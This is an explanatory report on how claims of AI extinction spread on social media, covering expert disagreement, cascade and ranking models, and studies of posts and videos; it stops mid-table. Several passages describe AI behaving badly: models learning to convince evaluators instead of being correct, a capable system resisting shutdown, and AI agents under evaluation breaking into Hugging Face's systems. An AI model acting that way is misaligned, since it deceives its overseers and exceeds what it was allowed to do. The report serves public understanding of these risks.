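# AI Catastrophe Claims on Social Media and the Gap Between Expert and Popular Views

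## The claims, the people who make them and the platforms that carry them

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. Some of the scientists who built the field take that possibility seriously, while others think it is close to fantasy. Their disagreement was once confined to a small circle of specialists but now also plays out on X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, often in posts of a few sentences or videos of a few minutes. Claims about AI catastrophe are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them, present evidence does not settle them, and they may be true.

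Worry about AI catastrophe goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Writers on specialist web forums such as LessWrong then developed arguments for it. According to Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, later popularised the worry and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018. In 2023, leading AI researchers signed two open letters expressing it. In 2026, a mass audience heard it from people inside the industry, most visibly in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in a thread on X (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

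The open letters made narrower claims than many later posts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In its letter, the institute asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and complained of a race between AI laboratories. Two months later the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Neither text gave a probability or a date. Politicians quickly took up the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis,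 Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*.

### Four claims that posts often merge

A post about AI catastrophe may claim that AI could in principle cause extinction, which needs only a plausible mechanism to support it. It may claim that extinction is likely, which requires a judgment about how capable AI will become, how it will behave and who will deploy it, with no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. If it gives a date, it also predicts the speed of progress, and it will be proved wrong if the date passes without a catastrophe. Or it may claim that companies are acting recklessly, which outsiders can examine now through incident reports and testimony.

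People hold these views in every combination. Newport (2026) denies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that today's companies can build the kind of machine the warnings describe, but still objects to the attempt. Bengio told diplomats in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that companies admit to catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solution. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive can still consistently call the companies reckless, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

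Social media posts often blur these distinctions. Coxon wrote in one thread that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that two companies are gambling with people's lives. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* added a percentage and a ten-year limit, but left it unclear whether the percentage applied to the event or only to its possibility. Such a figure is called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It often comes without a date or exact definition, so one person who answers "10 percent" may mean extinction within ten years while another means a permanent loss of human power at any time.

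### Why informed people disagree

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe rests on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. It lists three conditions: the systems must have the necessary abilities, such as deceiving people, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop them; they must tend to use those abilities against human wishes; and somebody must deploy them with enough access to do harm. A model could develop such a tendency even though no developer wants it, because developers shape models through training and cannot fully predict the result. They may reward a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but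 no better at producing correct answers. A model may also learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A capable system with a mistaken goal might resist shutdown because it could not pursue the goal once shut down. The argument extends to extinction when it includes superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. People might be unable to take back control from such a system, and it might use up resources they need to live.

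Critics object to different parts of the catastrophe argument. Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough, and that the idea of AI designing its own successors recycles a speculation from the 1960s. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing but deny that its power must grow with them. They argue that organisations adopt technology slowly and try it in minor roles before they trust it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, it would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They expect monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs to control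 much of the remaining risk. Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. If Ball is right, that helps to explain the story's prominence, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

Defenders of the argument have responded on the same points. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning its goals with theirs. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, argues that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because readers wish it were true. Part of the dispute can be tested, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting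 events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A security breach in the summer of 2026 changed the evidence for both camps. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said that current agents could not sustain autonomous operation, and had described the relevant abilities mostly from laboratory tests. Then AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had coincided in a real system. The experts' default reading was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. They did not predict a severe loss of control,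 but they did not find that uncertainty reassuring. The breach only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The fault came to light during testing, as they would expect, but the testing failed to contain the agents.

The two camps also differ over what a p(doom) figure can mean. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with the 2 percent chance that astronomers gave in early 2025 of the asteroid YR4 hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement settled which. In their view catastrophic misalignment is a similarly speculative risk, because the true probability might be zero and research could show whether it is. They therefore resist setting policy by multiplying such figures by the size of the disaster, which is how the 80 million expected deaths above were calculated.

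### What the scholarly literature offers

Peer-reviewed research on AI catastrophe shows little agreement even on what the subject is. On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for work connecting AI with existential or catastrophic risk, extinction, or rogue and uncontrollable machines. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates and screened the remaining 188. They kept 110 for closer reading, then discarded 29 of those. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

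Some of those papers define dangerous AI by its performance in games and on benchmarks. Many others invoke consciousness, self-awareness or autonomy, and tend to assume, without showing how, that machines will acquire these qualities. Discussion often moves from AI to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) without clearly explaining how one would lead to the other. The papers offer many probabilities, which are hard to compare. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others suggest that AI agents built on language models could lower the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. Hardly any of the papers consider the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that such futures depend on. Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argues that predictions of runaway growth in machine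 intelligence are extraordinary claims that lack sufficiently strong evidence.

The review supports the conclusion that the arguments are weak more firmly than the conclusion that the risk is low. Bareis and colleagues write of "a considerable proportion" or "a small number" of papers without giving counts, so the share of poor work among the 81 papers is unknown. They also have their own position, which is that attention should move from worst cases to the harms and power relations of existing AI. Their method excludes blogs and books, where they acknowledge much of this debate takes place, and their search came before the incidents of 2026.

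Even researchers who take existential risk seriously describe a similar disorder. *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review from the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, starts from the complaint that the field has no consolidated overview of the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Definitions of loss of control also differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively hand decisions over to machines, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* largely sets those cases aside and concentrates on AI that actively undermines oversight.

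### Who counts as an expert

Each study of expert views on AI risk decides who counts as an expert, and that choice can affect its results. Galanos describes a long rivalry between researchers who program AI with explicit symbols and rules and those who train neural networks. The first group, mindful of earlier periods when funding dried up, has often criticised talk of existential risk. Hinton, from the neural-network side, became one of the best-known people warning of that risk. A sample drawn mainly from one group could therefore give different answers from a sample drawn mainly from the other, even if everyone in both was an AI researcher.

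Much of the public argument involves people outside either group, such as the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who are well-known writers but not AI researchers. In October 2026 Alexander, irritated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a debate. Pinker preferred to write, and Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), in which he called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. In November Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and "AI doom".

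### How a feed selects posts

All four platforms use some form of engagement ranking, which means ordering a feed by predicted clicks, watch time, replies and shares. When someone opens the app, software gathers candidate posts, partly from accounts or communities the person follows and partly from material that people with similar habits responded to. A statistical model estimates the probability that the person will like, reply to, share or keep watching each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, filters out posts that break the rules and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top. The person's response then helps train the model.

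The weights a platform gives to likes and replies can change which post ranks higher. In the ranking code that X published in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. Suppose one post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 0.064. Another post, with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.155 and ranks higher, although users are less likely to like it. Neither part of the score measures whether a post is accurate. Companies revise such weights, so this example illustrates the method rather than the current feed.

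| Platform | Usual form of a post | How it reaches strangers | What the visible count records |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Short text, often with an image or clip | Reposts, quotations with added comment, and a recommended feed | Each display of the post, including to people who scroll past |
| YouTube | Video, from under a minute to several hours | Search, the home page and suggested videos, with weight on watch time and viewer satisfaction | Plays; for its short videos, every start or replay |
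| TikTok | Short vertical video | A recommended feed that depends little on whom the viewer follows | Each time the video starts to play |
| Reddit | Text, links and long comment threads | Up and down votes inside topic communities with volunteer moderators | Chiefly votes and comments |

Platform formats have been converging. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that competition from TikTok pushed other companies to fill their feeds with more recommended material. They regard research on the harms of these feeds as inconclusive, and they point out that recommendation systems are a kind of AI.

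Reach is the number of views or plays a post receives. Platforms count these differently, so a million views on X is not equivalent to a million views of a long YouTube video. Reach exceeds the number of viewers whenever someone sees the same post twice. It also doesn't measure agreement, since someone who watches to mock a post counts as much as someone it persuades.

That leaves three empirical questions. Do alarming claims about AI spread further than calm ones? Do they change as they spread, for instance by adding a date or dropping a condition? Do they move public opinion away from expert judgment? The third question is complicated because experts disagree among themselves and the public may not be more alarmed than they are.

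## Why alarming claims might spread further than calm ones

Long before social media platforms ranked posts by engagement, researchers were trying to explain why some hazards that specialists considered minor caused great alarm, while much deadlier ones caused little. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to cover both cases in *The Social Amplification of Risk*.

"The Social Amplification of Risk" borrows its main idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter strengthens some parts of a message, weakens others and sends on a new version. An accident, a leak or a discovery produces signals about a risk. Scientists, journalists, activists, government agencies and circles of friends act as "amplification stations", which notice only some of the signals, interpret them, attach values to them and pass on the result. People then respond by protesting, avoiding a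 product or demanding regulation, and news of their response starts the process again. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rival's trouble, but worldwide sales of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who had made it.

Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of information to affect how people respond to a risk: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it contains. Disputes among experts should increase concern about a risk that people already fear, because listeners conclude that nobody understands it. An event also causes more alarm if it seems to warn of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, since people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause a great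 deal. The same reasoning applies when officials resign "in conscience", since the public may take this as evidence that managers are hiding something, and resignations from AI companies fit that description well.

The framework also covers risks that society plays down, such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. It therefore can't show whether alarm about AI is excessive, and Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. They also acknowledged that they could not yet predict which risks would be amplified. *Social amplification of risk*, an early test of the framework, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shaped their impacts, but in ways systematically related to the hazards themselves. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe some experimental support from a 2015 study in which Moussaïd and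 colleagues passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain of people, and the message changed in ways that amplified the risk.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, tried to explain how concern can grow through repetition. They started from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible to the next person. Some people join because they lack information of their own and reasonably learn from what others appear to believe. Others have doubts but keep quiet or go along because they want approval. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can try to start a cascade.

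Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, after several years of heavy rain. Frightening stories appeared in the local press, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door to organise protests. The Environmental Protection Agency had found low levels of carcinogens and did not consider them a threat, but in August 1978 President Carter declared an emergency and the state agreed to move 239 families. Studies reporting miscarriages and damaged chromosomes received wide coverage before other scientists discredited them. Anyone who questioned the studies risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein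 cite follow-up research that found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

They chose Love Canal and two other cases as examples of costly mistakes, so we can't tell from these cases how often cascades spread mistakes. They also list the American civil rights struggle and the campaign against smoking among movements with striking examples of cascades, and write that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg (2026) makes this point in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* about Coxon's thread, whose reach is not evidence for its claims.

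### A cascade in numbers

Economists had already mathematically modeled the part that concerns learning from others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people deciding one after another whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new crop or a medical procedure. They assume that nobody cares about fitting in and that, at the start, either choice is equally likely to be right. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, and can see all earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

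For a claim on social media, adopting could mean endorsing the claim and rejecting could mean disputing it. Suppose the claim is true and each private signal is right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows their signal, so the second can work out what it was. The second person makes the same choice if their own signal agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two signals cancel out. The chance that both endorse the claim is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595. The chance that both dispute it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they disagree, and the third person follows their own signal, as the first did.

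Now suppose both have endorsed it. A third person whose own signal points the other way will still think the claim is about 57 percent likely to be true, and so will endorse it too. The third person would have endorsed it whatever their signal was, so their endorsement gives the fourth person no new information. The fourth person then reasons as the third did, and so does everyone after that, which is called an informational cascade.

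| People who have chosen | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.236 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.0004 |

About a quarter of cascades are wrong, even with a million people in them. That is only slightly better than one person relying on a single signal, who would be wrong 30 percent of the time. If eleven people revealed their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong 8 percent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a later review, describes this loss as a harm that people in a cascade do to those who come after them.

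If the best-informed person speaks first, the second person has good reason to copy them, and the cascade begins at once. A famous scientist's endorsement of a claim about AI could work in this way, and the thousands of reposts that followed would add no evidence. Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to break one. When private signals are right 75 percent of the time, society ends up in the correct cascade in 81 percent of cases. With an average of ten public signals per thousand people, that rises to 98 percent. On extinction from AI, however, such a signal may not arrive until it is too late to be useful.

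### Where feeds depart from the model

In the model, people choose once, in turn, and those who doubt a claim count as rejections. Social media users see posts that software has selected for them, and they don't see most of the people who read a claim, doubted it and scrolled past. They also see arguments and evidence as well as other people's choices, which should make cascades less likely. Many share a post because it is funny or supports their side, or because they want to mock it. Few have independent evidence about AI catastrophe, and a thousand people who have all read the same thread do not have a thousand separate signals.

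Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, built a model that is closer to a feed. Users see a sample of stories, endorse those they believe to be true and add one story of their own. A "virality weight" between 0 and 1 determines how often the feed picks a story by its popularity instead of at random. Popularity is useful up to a point because it reflects the judgment of earlier users who saw many other stories. But once the weight reaches a critical value, the feed can also settle into showing mostly false stories, even though most stories on the platform are true. Users who see mainly false stories form the wrong belief and endorse more false stories. In one example, where each story has a 55 percent chance of being right and users see seven stories and endorse three, the critical value is about 0.76.

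These users are rational, want to endorse the truth and know how the feed works, so the failure doesn't require ignorance or malice. Dasaratha and He find that a platform could reduce the danger by giving popularity little weight when a topic is new and more weight once independent information has accumulated. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) also models the feedback between ranking and users, and links it to misinformation and polarisation.

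Neither the original cascade model nor Dasaratha and He's version gives alarming claims an advantage over calm ones. If the first few influential people had dismissed the danger, the same process could have produced a cascade of unjustified calm. Any such advantage must come from something else, such as what people choose to click and share or what ranking software predicts they will respond to.

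### Clicks, shares and ranking

The largest experiment on what people click comes from Upworthy, an American website known for headlines designed to go viral. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors regularly wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained records of 22,743 trials and analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines. These included 53,699 headlines, seen about 205 million times. The researchers counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines only with others for the same story, so the story's subject could not explain the result.

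In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so one extra negative word brought roughly three more clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. The effect was reliable but small, and click rates for individual headlines ranged from zero to almost 15 percent.

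Words expressing sadness attracted clicks, as Robertson and colleagues had predicted, but words expressing anger and fear did not. Anger had no clear effect, and fear reduced clicks. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7 percent. The researchers suggest that clicking and sharing have different motives, since clicks are private while other people can learn something about a person from what they share. People do share negative news articles to social media more than other articles, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

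Ranking software may give alarming claims a further advantage. Platforms have a commercial reason to favour whatever holds attention, because most of their revenue comes from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains. The software's effect is hard to measure because an angry feed may simply belong to someone who follows angry people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues found a way to separate the software's effect on Twitter from users' choices of whom to follow. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed.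 Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological feed. The differences for anxiety and sadness were about half as large, at 0.23 and 0.22. Hostility towards the other political side was higher by 0.24, and participants felt worse about that side after reading the ranked tweets. They did not prefer the political tweets the software picked. Milli and colleagues also assembled a third feed from tweets that people said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, though perhaps more content that agreed with its readers.

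The audit is good evidence that Twitter's ranked feed was angrier overall than the feed people would have had from the accounts they chose themselves. It compared two finished feeds, so it can't show which part of the ranking system was responsible. It also didn't measure how far any particular tweet spread.

A newer experiment tested a different kind of ranking. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a comparison of three feeds over two months and roughly 20 million posts. The first was chronological, and the second imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms. The third gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive ones. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment. If the result holds on commercial platforms, companies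 could make their feeds less hostile without driving users away.

### Fear that lingers

Fear is different from anger and general negativity, and the best recent study of fear on TikTok, *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, goes against the idea that frightening content reaches more people. Shin, Chaudhary and their co-authors (2026) collected videos about food and nutrition through TikTok's service for researchers, using search terms such as "toxic food" and "never eat this" alongside neutral ones such as "healthy recipes". They then used an AI model to analyze the videos and classify 97,234 of them by whether they created unnecessary fear about food.

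The median fear video had 1,033 views, compared with 2,741 for other videos, but it was shared at a higher rate, with a median of about 1.4 shares per thousand views compared with 0.6. After the researchers adjusted for views, length, year and search terms, the rate for fear videos was still 1.7 to 2.1 times as high. The medians for views and sharing rates suggest that a video of either kind would get roughly one to two shares in total, so the higher rate only about made up for the smaller audience.

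Discussion of fear videos also lasted longer. Half of the comments arrived within 1.8 days, compared with 1.0 day for other videos. The comments were more often angry or disgusted, but hardly more fearful. Viewers also argued with each other. About 14 percent of replies under fear videos corrected or challenged a health claim, compared with 4 percent under other videos. About 9 percent made the alarm worse, compared with 1 percent under other videos.

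Some of this may reflect who makes fear videos. When Shin and Chaudhary compared videos of both kinds by the same creator, the sharing gap shrank to 1.2 times and the difference in how long discussion lasted was no longer statistically significant. They did not know how many followers each creator had, so smaller accounts might explain the lower views. They also could not tell whether viewers returned to old videos or TikTok kept recommending them to new people. When they checked the AI model against human judgments, only 64 percent of its fear labels were correct. These errors probably made the differences look smaller than they are.

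The TikTok and Upworthy results agree more than their titles suggest, as both studies found that fear did not attract a larger audience, even though negative words in general brought Upworthy more clicks. Twitter's ranked feed did contain more anxious tweets, but the effect was twice as large for angry ones. Together, the studies support an advantage for anger in ranking and for fear in sharing, but only weakly support the idea that frightening posts reach more people.

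### From politics, news and food to AI

None of these studies was designed to measure claims about AI, so applying them to AI requires some guesswork. The Twitter results probably apply best to posts that accuse someone. Views on extinction from AI do not divide neatly between two political sides, but the claim that companies are acting recklessly gives readers someone to blame and a reason to be angry. A post that only gives a probability of extinction is closer to the fear content that did poorly on Upworthy and TikTok. If the pattern carries over, accusations against AI companies should do better in ranked feeds than predictions of extinction alone. Coxon's thread contained both, so its success cannot show which mattered more.

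The Upworthy experiments tested different headlines for the same story. They suggest that an editor who makes a headline about AI more negative will gain a few clicks. They do not show that a pessimistic argument about AI will get more clicks than an optimistic one, because the two arguments would differ in much more than a few words.

Food videos are harder to compare with videos about AI catastrophe. Someone who sees a frightening video about breakfast cereal can stop buying it or warn a relative, which may be one reason people share such videos. Viewers of a warning about superintelligence rarely have anything so simple to do. Shin and Chaudhary also separated videos that created unnecessary fear from the rest, which included responsible reports of food recalls. Sorting videos about AI catastrophe this way would require first deciding whether the fear is justified, which is disputed.

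Results may also differ between platforms. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, in which the relationship between political content and engagement depended heavily on the platform. The evidence is also ageing. The Twitter audit took place before the company became X, and Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the site grew older. Even a lasting advantage for each alarming post would have little effect on what most people see if only a small share of AI videos mention extinction.

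## What studies of posts and videos find

To measure how much online discussion of AI concerns extinction, researchers sort posts or videos into categories and count them. They usually begin by collecting public posts that contain chosen keywords, and they transcribe videos with speech-recognition software. They read a sample, settle on categories, have a language model apply them to the rest and check some of its labels by hand. They can then count the posts in each category to show what people publish, or add up the views to get closer to what people see. The second method, known as weighting by reach, lets a few very popular videos dominate the result.

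Each step can introduce errors. A search for "AI danger" misses people who express the same worry in other words. A transcript leaves out images and on-screen captions, which may carry much of a short video's meaning. One remedy for TikTok, described in *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026), is to add written descriptions of successive frames.

Labeling errors distort counts most when a topic is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 videos are about extinction, and a model correctly labels 180 of them but also mislabels 2 percent of the other 9,800 as extinction videos. The resulting count is 376, almost twice the true number, even though the model labels about 98 percent of all the videos correctly.

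### Extinction in 25,000 videos

In 2026 the newsletter Free Systems published *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from that year, which together had more than 2 billion views. Its researchers searched for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos. Two language models discarded irrelevant videos, rechecked the rest and assigned each to a topic. The researchers tuned this process against samples they had checked by hand and also watched many of the videos.

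They divided the videos into those that adopt AI and those that resist it. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1. Most adopting videos offered entertainment or practical advice, such as AI-generated dancing pandas and tips for finding a job. Among resisting videos, the most common topic was the complaint that AI steals artists' work. Existential risk came well behind that, and also behind deepfakes and job losses. The last column below shows each topic's share multiplied by three quarters for adopting topics and by one quarter for resisting ones.

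| Topic | Side | Share of that side | Rough share of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and visual effects | Adopting | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | Adopting | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | Adopting | 15% | 11% |
| Creative theft | Resisting | 22% | 5.5% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Resisting | 19% | 5% |
| Job losses | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
| General dislike of AI | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
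| Existential risk | Resisting | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | Resisting | 6% | 1.5% |

The 2 percent figure for existential risk assumes that resisting videos receive a quarter of all views. Free Systems weighted the topics by views, but its 3-to-1 ratio of adopting to resisting videos appears to be a count of videos. If resisting videos averaged twice as many views as adopting videos, existential risk would make up about 3 percent of views, and if they averaged half as many, about 1 percent. The topics in the table cover only 81 percent of resisting content. If all the rest were about extinction, the total would still be below 7 percent, assuming resisting videos receive a quarter of views.

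Even 2 percent of 2 billion views is 40 million views. Many of the most popular videos in this category showed Geoffrey Hinton or another well-known figure giving a warning, or summarised what such people had said. Another called AI "very demonic". The category also included a video about the danger of an Anthropic model falling into the wrong hands. Such misuse need not involve extinction, so the true share of videos that predict human extinction may be lower than 2 percent.

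Readers of the article raised two objections to the 3-to-1 ratio. One reader questioned whether a silly AI-generated clip expresses a positive view of AI, since its creator may just find the software useful. Leaving out memes and effects would reduce the ratio to about 1.7 to 1 and raise the share for existential risk to about 3 percent. The other pointed out that the study classified what creators published, not how audiences responded. A video with 2 million views counts as adoption even if the comments are full of complaints about "AI slop".

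Comments can differ considerably in tone from the video they respond to. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026) separately scored 28,341 TikTok videos about mental health and 80,130 comments. Videos on emotional topics were often negative, while the comments tended to be more mixed or positive.

Free Systems collected its videos before Coxon's thread in September 2026, so its figures can't show whether extinction became a more common subject afterwards. The article also describes discussion of existential risk as far more common on X than on YouTube or TikTok. That may well be true, but the researchers did not collect posts from X.

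### What people write about on Reddit and elsewhere

Large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly limited, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), and much of the recent work uses Reddit. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for descriptions of harm from AI. The model picked out about 575,000 posts. Everyday frustration was the most common complaint, appearing in 45 percent of them, while 16 percent concerned false or inaccurate answers and 14 percent concerned psychological distress. One of the four subcategories of distress includes both fear of extinction and anxiety about losing a career.

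This doesn't mean that extinction was almost absent from Reddit. Rowe and colleagues were studying harms that people had experienced, so they kept posts about hypothetical dangers only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. They would have excluded a calm argument that AI will probably kill everyone. They also left out comments, where much of Reddit's arguing takes place.

To check the model's accuracy, the researchers examined 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. About 35 of the kept posts described AI harm, which suggests that roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 did not. Only about one of the rejected posts should have been kept, so they reported that the model finds 97 percent of relevant posts. But the model rejected up to nine times as many posts as it kept. If it was wrong about one in 50 of those, it could have missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found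 closer to 80 percent. One error in a sample of 50 is too little evidence to choose between these figures.

Two other studies of Reddit found similarly everyday concerns. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, collected 12,324 posts about AI from a community for teenagers and grouped them into eight themes, none of which was extinction. Posts about the future dealt mainly with jobs, the replacement of humans and AI's water use. AI appeared in 0.43 percent of the community's posts from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08 percent in the first seven months of 2026. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used software to find recurring features in 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT community. Of the 86 features left after they set aside some, such as those about product releases, 80 concerned either ordinary use of the product or emotional involvement with it. However, people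 post only what they think is worth posting, and software that looks for common features can easily miss a rare one.

How often existential risk comes up depends heavily on which communities researchers sample. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied one Reddit community devoted to AI dangers and another for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They put 146 of 1,185 classified posts, or 12 percent, under alignment, existential risk and AI systems that act on their own. One writer said they were "genuinely terrified" after following what experts said about the risk. Fear was strongest in posts about control and technical risk, while posts about dependence on chatbots contained more sadness and disgust. Sampling only these two communities would make existential risk look like a major topic on Reddit, although it hardly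 comes up in samples of teenagers.

Discussion on LessWrong, where catastrophe has been a central subject from the start, shifted towards more tangible dangers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among 884 posts about AI risk or alignment from the year before and the year after the release, the share that leaned towards tangible dangers, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware, rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent. The other posts leaned towards abstract dangers, such as a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal. Most writers discussed both kinds, so the change did not come from the forum splitting into two groups. The size of the change is uncertain because many posts mixed the two kinds and the software that sorted them agreed with human readers in 34 of 40 cases.

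*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports that, among posts about generative AI from China, 62 percent of those on long-term and existential risk were negative, compared with 64 percent of those on privacy and data security and 83 percent of those on misinformation and deepfakes. Some people evidently bring up existential risk to discuss it neutrally or to dismiss it, so counting every mention as a sign of alarm would overstate how alarmed people are.

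### Do short posts and videos amplify alarm?

The claim that short posts and videos spread alarm could mean that more of them are alarming, that their tone is more negative, or that they reach a bigger audience. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test because it covers both short and long formats. The study analyzed 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024 that discussed using language models for health, drawn from news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. It measured how positive the wording of each item was, whether it mentioned risks, and whether it placed the subject in a wider social or political context.

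| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Emotional tone | Gave wider context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
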